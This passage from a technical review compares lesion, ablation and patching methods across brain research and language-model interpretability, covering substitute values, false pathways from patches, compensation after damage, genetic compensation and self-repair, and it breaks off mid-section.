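Nave, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, studied 252 patients before and after surgery for a slow-growing brain tumour. They built a network linking changes in test scores to damage in areas of cortex and in white matter tracts, the bundles of fibres that connect areas. At their main threshold, 10 of the 15 test measures for the left hemisphere had a "many-to-many" relationship with the tracts, meaning that each measure was linked to several tracts, at least one of which was also linked to other measures. Letter fluency (listing words that start with a given letter) was linked to 12 tracts. In the right hemisphere, only 3 of 17 measures showed this pattern, and most were not linked to any tract.

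These links are correlations and have the same problem that Mah and colleagues identified. In the left hemisphere, damage was correlated in about 85% of tract pairs, so even if letter fluency depended on just one tract, it would probably still correlate with damage to several others. The threshold also did not correct for the number of links tested. Nave and colleagues conclude that deficits are more closely related to damaged tracts than to damaged cortex. The difference in average correlation was not significant after correction in either hemisphere, but another of their measures supported the conclusion on the left.

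### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Patients with the same symptom often have damage in different parts of the brain. Lesion network mapping tries to explain this by finding a network that includes all the damaged sites. For each site, researchers use data from about 1,000 healthy people to look up how activity there correlates with activity elsewhere in the brain, then combine the results across patients.

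van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, show that the basic method reduces to

$$\text{map} = \sum_{s} m_s C$$

where *C* is a table of the average correlations between regions in healthy people, and *m*ₛ marks the regions damaged in patient *s*. Each patient picks out some rows of the same table, and the method adds them up. The more widely the lesions are scattered, the closer the total comes to the sum of all the rows, which is the same for every condition.

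Van den Heuvel and colleagues took a set of lesions that disrupted people's sense of controlling their own actions and replaced the real sites with random ones 1,000 times. The median correlation between the resulting maps and the original map was 0.84. The researchers also compared 102 networks from published studies of many conditions and found an average strength of correlation of 0.40, so the networks were similar but far from identical.

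The formula also can't represent interactions, because it always computes the map for two lesions as the sum of their separate maps. Nothing like the Sprague effect could appear in that sum.

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method, replied with a reanalysis of their own data. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Voyles Askham, 2026) reports their claim that they already test whether a map is specific to a condition, and that their maps pass. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that derives every network from one table. František Váša of King's College London thinks the truth is somewhere in between, because overlap between maps doesn't prove that they contain nothing specific to a condition.

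Váša's position seems right, and it suggests that a convincing study would need a control like the one in *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit*. The researchers moved each patient's sites of tissue loss to random places, kept the table of correlations the same, and reported only regions where the real sites converged more than the random ones. This removes convergence that any scattered set of sites would produce. Showing that the remaining regions are specific to depression would also require a comparison with other conditions.

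### What testing combinations costs

The Space Invaders network has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations of working and removed neurons, and more than two quadrillion combinations of connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the components, which required about 70,000 different combinations. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

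If a component's credit has a standard deviation of *s* from one order to the next, the standard error after *m* random orders is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

For the lamp's mains supply, *s* is about 37, so 100 orders give an estimate of 16.7 with a standard error of 3.7, and 1,000 orders reduce the error to 1.2. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 orders to look for interactions between connections, and they describe their cut-off for a notable interaction as arbitrary.

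Most combinations of damaged regions never occur in patients. In their 2016 study of strokes, Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations. They had only 77 patterns of damage for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right, so they trained a model to predict how patients would have done with each of the 256. The resulting Shapley values depend on predictions for combinations that no patient in the study had.

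Testing pairs is a compromise that requires fewer experiments than testing larger combinations. GPT-2 Small's heads form only 10,296 pairs. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tried this on an artificial system whose structure he had designed. He used the results of single and paired removals to train a model to predict the effects of removals it hadn't seen. With 56 pairs instead of 4, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The model reliably identified redundant pairs but not pairs that worked better together than apart, so it recovered only part of the known structure. Testing pairs also misses any effect that depends on three or more components, but testing triples can require far more experiments. Yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, for example, form about 36 billion triples.

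Better algorithms may not remove the difficulty. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of the problem of finding a circuit in a simple type of neural network. They proved that many are intractable, meaning that under standard assumptions no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. For some versions, even an approximate answer is intractable. These proofs concern the hardest cases, and a trained network may be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues also found less ambitious questions that an algorithm can answer efficiently.

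## What takes the place of a removed component

To compare combinations of components, researchers have to decide what counts as a component not working. Jonas and Kording forced transistors permanently on, but they could also have forced them off. Researchers face the same choice with artificial networks, because the next layer takes a number from every neuron, and a removed neuron's output has to be replaced with some other number. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the neuron's signal with any damage the substitute does.

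Suppose a neuron has an activity *h* of 8 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 10 when it is plural. The network also has a weak clue *c* from elsewhere, which is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. It answers "plural" if

$$y = (h - 9) + c$$

is positive and "singular" if it is negative. Both kinds of sentence are equally common.

| Value of *h* | *y*, singular subject | *y*, plural subject | Correct answers |
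|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Always 0 | −9.5 | −8.5 | 50% |
| Always 9 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 8 or 10 at random | −1.5 or 0.5 | −0.5 or 1.5 | 50% |

Setting the neuron to 0 gives it a value it never normally takes, and the network then outputs "singular" every time, which halves its accuracy. Setting it to 9 removes only the difference between 8 and 10, and the weak clue is enough for the network to answer correctly. A random value also halves the accuracy, but because half the sentences get the value that belongs to the other kind of sentence.

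The result for 0 correctly shows that the network depends on the neuron being near 9. But a constant could provide that value, so the result doesn't show whether the neuron's information matters.

### Choosing the substitute

AI researchers use several kinds of ablation, which differ in how much of the component's normal behaviour they keep:

- Zero ablation sets the activity to 0 for every input and keeps nothing.
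- Mean ablation uses the component's average activity. It keeps the usual level and removes the variation.
- Resample ablation uses the activity from another input, chosen at random. Every value is one the component really produces, but it no longer has anything to do with the current input.
- Counterfactual ablation uses the activity from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. It keeps whatever the two inputs have in common.
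- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage. Researchers find it by training that constant while every weight in the network stays fixed.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation. If *M*(*X*) is the network's normal output for input *X*, and *M*(*X*, *a*) is its output with the component held at *a*, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

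where the loss ℒ measures how far apart the two outputs are. In the example above, suppose 90% of the sentences are singular and the loss is the share of changed answers. The neuron's mean is then 8.2, which makes every plural sentence come out wrong. Any constant between 8.5 and 9.5 changes no answers at all.

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all remove everything the component conveys about the current input. Optimal ablation substitutes the constant that gives the lowest average loss, so it can't do more damage than zero or mean ablation, which also substitute constants. It can't do more damage than resample ablation either, because the loss from a random substitute is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from the other three methods must come from the substitute,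 which can make the network treat one input as another or put the network in a state that never arose in training.

They compared these methods on the attention heads and neuron blocks of GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object task. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. By their argument, at least two thirds of the effect measured with the other three methods came from the value put in the component's place.

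The ranking of components changed too. Li and Janson treated counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods and compared the other methods' rankings with its ranking. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.907 for optimal ablation. These figures measure only agreement between methods, because counterfactual ablation isn't ground truth.

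The choice of ablation method also affects which circuits look good. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections and removed the rest by optimal ablation, the best circuit they found had a loss 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand looked close to the best possible for its size under optimal ablation, since a computer search reduced the loss by only 29%. The same circuit would look poor under the other methods, where the search found smaller circuits with a loss 84% to 85% lower.

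Li and Janson also looked for the layers that recall facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. The usual method adds random noise to the words that name the subject, then restores the original activity in some layers to see how much of the answer's lost probability returns. With this method, the best group of five neighbouring attention layers restored 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups around the middle of the network restored about 7.0%. Replacing the subject with an optimal constant instead of adding noise showed a clearer difference between layers, with the best group restoring 42.6% and the middle groups only 1.7%.

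The substitute matters in newer models too, as Han and colleagues found when they averaged neurons instead of patching them.

In optimal ablation, researchers train the constant that replaces the component's output on the task, so the constant can supply part of the answer, for example by shifting the network towards the more common answer. Optimal ablation measures how well the network could do without the component's information, but a network that really lost the component might do much worse.

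### Removing a component or training without it

Researchers can avoid choosing a substitute by training a new network without the component. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, shows that this can give a very different answer than removing the component after training.

Tian's networks label every position in a long sequence, for example by identifying which of two ancestral populations each stretch of a chromosome came from. Each block of a network reads a window around every position, and stacking nine blocks widens the window from 9 positions to 2,049. Engineers usually assume the network can't use anything outside this window.

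But many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activity to a standard range:

$$z_t = \gamma\,\frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

If the layer calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ along the whole sequence, the result at every position depends on every other position. The network can then detect, for example, that most of the sequence belongs to the first population, which is nearly all the information needed to label it if the label rarely changes. On artificial sequences of this kind, a network with a window of 9 positions labelled 96.7% of positions correctly. Perfect use of the whole sequence would give 97.6%, and Tian estimated that the best possible score from 9 positions alone was 54.8%.

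Tian then measured how much the eight blocks that widen the window contribute to accuracy. On simulated chromosomes, removing them from a trained network lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, but a network trained without them was only 4.2 points less accurate than the full one. On real human chromosomes, the losses were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.

To find out why, Tian changed only what the normalisation layers average over. The table gives the loss in percentage points for three of the five versions.

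| Normalisation | Loss from removal | Loss after retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Separate for each position | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Along the whole sequence | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |

Tian's explanation is that each block contains its own normalisation layers, so removing the block also cuts part of the path that carries the summary of the sequence. The measured effect of removing the blocks therefore includes the loss of information that a retrained network gets from its remaining normalisation layers.

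The comparison is good evidence that normalisation can supply most of the context, but weaker evidence about how removal reduced performance. Removal reduced performance by about the same amount in every version, and with only two labels, losses this large leave a network not far above guessing. Nearly all the difference between the versions comes from retraining. Each block adds its output to a running total, so leaving that output out is the same as replacing it with zero, although Tian describes the removal as needing no replacement value. The remaining layers may therefore also have failed because they received totals they had never seen. Replacing each block's output with its average would have been a simple check.

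Removal tests the existing network, while retraining tests whether a network can learn the task some other way. Tian prefers retraining where removal cuts a shared path. That is sensible for an engineer deciding whether to include the blocks, but the retrained network may have learned a different strategy, so the 4.2 points don't measure how much the original network relied on its long-range blocks.

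The problem also affects only certain designs. Tian checked the code of thirteen published models and found that only two had normalisation layers of this kind. The effect weakens as labels change more often. Where it is a risk, Tian recommends training one more network with normalisation restricted to single positions and checking whether the conclusion changes.

### Can a patch create the pathway it finds?

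A substitute can also produce the expected behaviour by a route that the intact network doesn't use. The debate about this concerns a precise form of activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activity along only one direction. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and *p*_A and *p*_B are the activities along it on inputs A and B, patching from A into B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

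In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate the problem using a network that copies a number, *x*. Its three hidden units have activities (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The first unit carries *x* but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activity from a run on 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along the diagonal direction between the first two units instead changes the hidden activities to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This second patch uses variation in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally silent. Judged by the output alone, it succeeds as well as patching the third unit, which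 normally determines the output.

Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They studied a block of neurons between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the entire block slightly increased it. When they left out the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Such directions span at least three quarters of the block's dimensions.

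The method doesn't fail everywhere. A direction trained in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the ignored part was removed.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed the search method, objected to the word "illusion". They pointed out that the test would also label the third unit, the correct answer in the toy network, an illusion. The output weights ignore part of that unit's direction, because a change in *h*₃ can cancel a change in *h*₂. Patching again without that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

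Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The patch that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they took as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large percentage reduction in the logit difference can also correspond to a small change in probability. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not have worked for other pairs.

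The criticism of the test is correct, and Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the toy network depend on how you choose the axes. But the case from GPT-2 doesn't depend on that test alone. A patch along one direction has a large effect there, which is odd when patching the whole block does nothing useful. The block might contain two signals that normally cancel, like the immobiliser and the key chip in the previous section, but Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many blocks would contain such a pair. Their reply about the 4.2% is also reasonable. Several components usually share the work in this circuit, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

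Later work treats the dispute as part of a wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions create activity unlike anything the network normally produces. This can happen even when each unit's value is one it normally takes. Suppose two units' activities always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Such activity is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway.

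One suggested remedy is to measure how unusual the patched activity is. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this and flags activity too far from the normal range. If a flagged patch also has a substantial effect, the library labels it a possible false pathway.

To test such measures, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. The pathways were inactive on every normal test sentence, so the researchers could tell which patches relied on a pathway by switching the pathways off. Among patches that produced the intended answer, they scored each measure by how often it ranked a patch that relied on a planted pathway as more suspicious than one that didn't, with guessing expected to score 0.5.

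Two measures based on distance from normal activity scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about "he" and "she", so the misleading patches tended to look more normal than the others. The measure that *reward-lens* uses was inconsistent, ranging from 0.82 for GPT-2 on one task to 0.32 for a larger model on another.

Liu and Chen had more success looking at what happens after the patch. They restricted later neurons to their range in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refinement helped in some of those models, but no version was reliable.

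When researchers ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" and "she" task relied on those pathways. So a search that rewards only the right output will readily use a false pathway if a strong one exists. It is less clear whether ordinary models contain such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches showed signs of one. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test, but the researchers had barred that search from using the genuine direction. These checks would also miss false pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range. Makelov and colleagues were therefore right that a patch can succeed through a false pathway, but nobody yet knows how often this happens in models that researchers haven't altered.

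### Silencing part of a brain

Neuroscientists have several ways to silence brain tissue, though they can't set a neuron to its average activity. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) compares the silencing methods used in research on the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound.

| Method | What else it can affect | Duration |
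|---|---|---|
| Surgical lesion | Nerve fibres passing through, blood supply, connected areas that later degenerate | Permanent |
| Drugs that increase inhibition | Neighbouring tissue that the drug spreads into | Minutes to days |
| Cooling | Neighbouring tissue, and areas that cooled blood vessels supply | Minutes to about an hour |
| Light, acting on cells with an added light-sensitive protein | Connected cells, and tissue that the light warms | Milliseconds to hours |

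The fibres may link two other regions and be unrelated to the tissue around them. A surgeon who cuts them also disconnects those regions, much as Tian's removals cut a shared path. Some chemical lesions avoid this by killing cells and sparing the fibres.

Neighbouring tissue can also mislead researchers. Many studies attributed poor sound localisation to the loss of the primary auditory cortex. In one experiment that Slonina and colleagues describe, the full deficit appeared only after silencing both the primary area and a neighbouring area, rather than either one alone.

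Temporary methods also rarely silence an area completely. Drugs and cooling leave more activity in the deeper layers of the cortex, and light may not reach every cell. Other regions may then respond to the leftover activity as if it were a real signal, even if it no longer carries information about the sound. Li and Janson describe a similar effect in artificial networks, where a substitute makes the network respond to one input as if it were another.

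Permanent lesions and temporary silencing give conflicting evidence about whether rodents need the primary auditory cortex to detect a sound. The lesions caused no impairment, but silencing caused mild to severe impairment. Other circuits may have taken over after the lesions, or the rodents may have learned another way to do the task. If so, the lesion results understate what the area normally does. Alternatively, sudden silencing may have disrupted other regions that can detect sounds without the primary auditory cortex.

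Slonina and colleagues think temporary silencing shows more clearly what an area normally takes part in. That seems reasonable for methods that act before the brain can adapt, but silencing one area could still disrupt others, and the studies also differed in how much tissue they silenced. Rodents can detect sounds without this area, at least after some time, and the temporary results alone don't show that the area normally detects them.

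For other tasks, the two methods give the same result. In carnivores such as cats and ferrets, both permanent lesions and cooling of the auditory cortex severely impair the ability to locate a sound. Since lesions and cooling have different side effects, their agreement is much better evidence that the area matters than either result alone.

### Checking for damage from the substitute

The same reasoning supports using more than one substitute in artificial networks. If zero ablation makes a head look essential and mean ablation doesn't, the network probably depends more on the head's average output than on how that output varies with the input. Agreement between methods is most convincing when they could go wrong in different ways. Zero and mean ablation of an entire block would both cut any path that runs through it, so they could agree and both be wrong about which component matters.

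A second check is to remove randomly chosen components of the same number and size, which is particularly useful when a removal does severe damage. When Cui and colleagues zeroed 1% of the shared weights they had identified in Qwen2.5-7B, its perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. A model that gave equal probability to each of its roughly 150,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model did much worse than uniform guessing. Lost information alone can't explain that, because a model with no information could still give every token equal probability.

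Cui and colleagues compared their results with models that had lost randomly chosen weights. This comparison helps show whether it matters which weights are removed, but the two removals may not be similar in size. Their importance score multiplies each weight by a measure of how sensitive the model is to it, so it tends to select large weights. Removing the same number of random weights would usually be a smaller change to the model.

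Researchers can also remove a component gradually, which Li and Janson do by mixing its normal activity *h* with the substitute *a*:

$$h' = \alpha h + (1 - \alpha)a$$

Lowering α from 1 to 0 takes the network from its normal state to full removal of the component. In the singular and plural example, if the component's value moves towards 0, the network gets every plural sentence wrong once α falls below 0.85, even though 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence remains at that point. Moving the value towards 9 shrinks the difference in the same way but never changes an answer. Such an early failure suggests that the substitute is causing the errors. In brains, experimenters can vary the dose of a drug or the strength of the light, although a larger dose may also spread further.

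## How the rest of the system responds to a removal

Even a clean removal can mislead, because the remaining components react to it. Imagine a boat with eight rowers and a passenger. One rower stops, the other seven pull harder, and the boat keeps its speed. Someone who measures only speed will conclude that the rower wasn't contributing. Then the passenger jumps overboard. The boat rocks, the crew lose their rhythm and the boat slows, so the same observer may conclude that the passenger was rowing.

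When a component is removed, the rest of the system can compensate for the loss, which makes the component look less important than it is. The removal can also disturb the remaining components, which makes the missing one look essential to a function it never performed. Neurologists call this disturbance diaschisis when damage to one part of the brain temporarily impairs distant, intact parts.

The two can be hard to tell apart, even for someone who watches the whole recovery, because in both cases the boat may slow for a few seconds and then pick up speed again. The observer has to watch the rowers to find out whether they have taken over someone else's work or just gone back to their own.

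### Skills that survive a lesion but not a temporary silencing

Rats in Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. The laboratory had already found that trained rats could still do this after losing their motor cortex, a region at the brain's surface that helps control movement. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues instead silenced the part of the motor cortex that controls the forepaw with muscimol, a drug that wears off within hours. All five rats had severe difficulty with the task.

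According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the researchers noticed the discrepancy by chance. Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area with a toxin to see whether this had the same effect. The paper describes a rat that failed the task after the weakest injection of the drug but performed normally ten days after a permanent lesion.

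The rats had no chance to practise between the lesion and the test, and they made the same idiosyncratic paw movements as before. This is evidence against the usual explanation, that lesioned animals relearn the task. The drug acted on a much smaller area than the lesions did, so it didn't impair performance by disabling more tissue. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also impaired performance, even though the same stimulation was too weak to move a resting rat's paw. The circuits that perform the skill seem to work without the motor cortex but are disrupted by a sudden change in the signals it sends them.

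Otchy and colleagues couldn't test this directly in rats, because nobody knew exactly which circuits those were, so they tested it in zebra finches. A male finch sings one learned song, and a brain area called HVC controls its timing. HVC receives input from another area, Nif. Five birds that had lost Nif on both sides started singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young finches or of adults without an HVC. An injection slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug probably wasn't leaking into HVC.

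The researchers then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC's resting activity fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and by the third HVC's activity during singing differed from the old pattern by no more than ordinary drift would explain. Birds that lost more of Nif showed larger changes in HVC, which suggests that the changes came from the loss of input rather than the shock of the current.

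A simple model shows how HVC could recover. Suppose its neurons form a chain in which each one fires when its total input exceeds 10. It gets 8 from the previous neuron and 4 from Nif. Without Nif the total is only 8, so the neuron stays silent, the next one gets no signal, and the song breaks off. But many neurons adjust themselves when they fire less than usual. One simple rule changes the threshold θ by

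$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - r^{*})$$

where *r* is the neuron's current firing rate, *r*\* is its usual rate and η is a small positive number. A neuron that fires too little lowers its threshold. Once the threshold drops below 8, the chain works again without Nif.

Otchy and colleagues simulated a more realistic chain with several such rules. The simulations predicted that songs would slow down after the lesion and that more of them would end early, and both happened in the real birds. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery, and their recordings come from only four birds. Still, they measured the disturbance in HVC directly, which is much stronger evidence than the behaviour alone. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told The Scientist that people could have suspected such effects at a distance but that nobody had shown them so explicitly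 (*Complications of Brain Manipulations*).

Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" for a behaviour if the behaviour needs its activity in the short term but gets no essential information from it. An "instructive" area supplies information or a computation that isn't available elsewhere. On this account Nif is permissive for adult song, but young finches need it to learn a song by imitation. Rats likewise need their motor cortex to learn the lever task.

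A later experiment limits how far this applies. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that shining light for 200 milliseconds on light-sensitive nerve endings from Nif didn't disrupt the song of four birds, although the light changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds. HVC may be able to keep working through a brief disturbance but not through hours without its usual input. The light may also have been a weaker intervention than muscimol, since it acted only on the endings in HVC.

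### How long to wait before testing

An eye-movement experiment shows how hard it is to choose between the two explanations without recordings from the other areas. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe two areas of the monkey brain that can trigger quick eye movements: the frontal eye field at the front of the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Monkeys recover from permanently losing either area, but not from losing both. This suggests two independent routes, either of which is enough to trigger the movements.

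Other researchers then numbed the superior colliculus with lidocaine and stimulated the frontal eye field. If the routes were independent, the stimulation should have moved the eyes as usual. In about half the cases the eyes didn't move at all, and in the rest, where they landed varied more than usual. Bell and Bultitude conclude that the frontal eye field can take over after a permanent lesion, but only once the brain has had time to reorganise.

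Otchy's finding suggests another possibility. The frontal eye field may always have been able to produce eye movements without the superior colliculus, and numbing the colliculus may have temporarily disturbed the brainstem circuits that both areas use. The eye movements fit both explanations. The comparison is also weak because the lesion studies tested movements the monkeys made themselves, whereas the numbing study tested movements the experimenters triggered with a current.

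Recovery can also take much longer than it did after the Nif lesions. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently blocked the output of some of HVC's inhibitory neurons, using a virus carrying part of the tetanus toxin, which stops neurons from releasing their chemical signals. The finches sang normally for a day or two, but by day 10 their song bore no resemblance to the original. It began to return after 40 to 50 days, and by about day 70 it was very similar to the song before the injection.

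A researcher who tested these birds after three weeks would have concluded that the silenced neurons were essential for song, but the same test after ten weeks would have suggested that they weren't needed. On day 70, HVC neurons still fired less than normal at night, while those in RA, the next area along the pathway, fired more. So the circuit hadn't simply returned to its earlier state, the way HVC seemed to after losing Nif. Apparently it was compensating by producing the same song in a different way, although the night-time recordings can't show whether activity during singing was abnormal too.

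Reviewers of a later version of the study, Torok's *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, asked for something more basic, direct evidence that the virus had reached inhibitory neurons in particular. The paper also claims that the song recovers without LMAN, an area that finches need for learning by trial and error. That would suggest the birds weren't relearning the song in the usual way, but one reviewer objected that the evidence was only example recordings without measurements.

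Other recoveries do seem to depend on feedback. In *Auditory-Dependent Vocal Recovery in Adult Male Zebra Finches*, Thompson, Wu and colleagues destroyed small parts of HVC and found that the song recovered in about a week. This recovery depends on hearing, and it improves after a lesion to a second pathway. In the Sprague effect in cats, a second lesion also helps restore a behaviour.

Waiting longer gives a disturbance time to settle, but it also gives the brain more time to compensate. Researchers who study human patients usually have little choice about timing, and Bell and Bultitude note that these researchers typically see patients days, weeks or even years after an injury. They also mention that patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye fields were worse at suppressing unwanted eye movements, but temporarily disrupting the same area with magnetic pulses improved people's ability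 to do so. These effects are in opposite directions, so they can't differ only in size.

Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, point out that tissue that looks healthy on a brain scan may respond abnormally because it is connected to the damaged area. This tissue may cause the symptom, but most lesion-mapping methods count it as working. Seghier and Price also ask whether a region was ever "necessary" if the symptoms last only until other circuits adapt. They prefer to call such a region "critical", meaning that damage to it affects processing and might cause symptoms at some point.

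Seghier and Price discuss Paul Grobstein's argument that a lesion can show what the remaining tissue is able to do but not that the lost tissue was necessary. If the behaviour survives, the rest of the brain must be sufficient for it. If the behaviour disappears, the rest of the brain may still contain everything it needs but be too disturbed to use it. This argument is good for a single test soon after an injury but weaker when a deficit lasts for years, because a temporary disturbance would have had time to pass. They accept that some regions are necessary, but add that permanent deficits usually follow large lesions, which makes it hard to work out which damaged part mattered.

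### Compensation within seconds

A system can sometimes compensate even when a component is silenced only temporarily. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. While a mouse waits, the activity of neurons on both sides of an area at the front of the cortex predicts which movement it will make. The researchers used light to silence the area briefly.

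Hu and colleagues explain that silencing one side in some trials and both in others helps distinguish three possibilities: each side might keep its own copy of the plan independently, the two sides might keep separate copies but correct each other, or each might depend on constant input from the other. When Li and colleagues silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the right pattern once the light was off. When they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the waiting period.

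Only the second possibility fits both results. If the copies were independent, a side that lost its plan could not have recovered it. If each side depended on constant input from the other, silencing one should have disrupted both. The recovery was much too fast for the brain to have grown new connections or relearned the task, so the existing connections were enough. Someone who silenced only one side and looked only at the movement might have decided that the silenced side played little part in planning.

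### Why deleting a gene can do less harm than weakening it

Organisms can also compensate for a missing gene, sometimes so well that removing the gene does less harm than reducing its activity. A cell makes a protein by copying the gene into RNA and then building the protein from that copy. A knockout changes the gene itself, while a knockdown interferes with the RNA, which usually lowers the amount of protein without eliminating it.

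In zebrafish, the gene *egfl7* helps blood vessels develop. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, found that knocking down the gene caused severe vessel defects, whereas most fish with a disabling mutation in it had no obvious defects. To test whether the knockdown was harming the fish through an unrelated toxic effect, they gave it to fish that already had the mutation. An unrelated effect should have harmed these fish as much as normal ones. The mutants were less sensitive to the knockdown, so most of the harm in normal fish must have come from losing the gene's product.

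The mutants had increased activity in several other genes, including some from a related family called emilins, but the fish with the knockdown did not.

The response seems to begin with the faulty RNA. Cells destroy many RNA copies that contain a premature stop signal. In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) found that related genes in zebrafish and mouse cells become more active only if the cell destroys this RNA. This response is called transcriptional adaptation. Mutations that stopped the gene from producing any RNA didn't trigger it and had more severe effects. Many of the genes that became more active had sequences similar to the destroyed RNA.

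To illustrate the paradox, suppose an embryo needs 60 units of protein and normally gets 100 from the gene and 20 from a related gene. A knockdown that leaves 30% of the gene's protein gives the embryo 30 + 20 = 50 units, which isn't enough. A knockout that raises the related gene's output to 70 gives it 0 + 70 = 70 units, which is enough. A mutation that stops the gene from making any RNA leaves the embryo with only the related gene's usual 20 units, which is too few.

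A healthy knockout animal isn't good evidence that the missing gene does nothing in a normal animal. Researchers can check whether related genes have compensated by becoming more active, either by measuring those genes' activity or by making a second mutant that produces no RNA from the original gene. A simpler possible explanation for a harmless knockout is that another gene was already doing the same job and didn't become more active.

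### Self-repair in language models

The weights of a trained language model stay fixed during a removal, so it can't relearn anything or adjust its thresholds. Its later components can still behave differently, because they read a residual stream that no longer contains the removed component's output. AI researchers call the result self-repair when it makes up for part of the loss. For a component that helps the model choose the right token, they can measure it as

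$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total loss}$$

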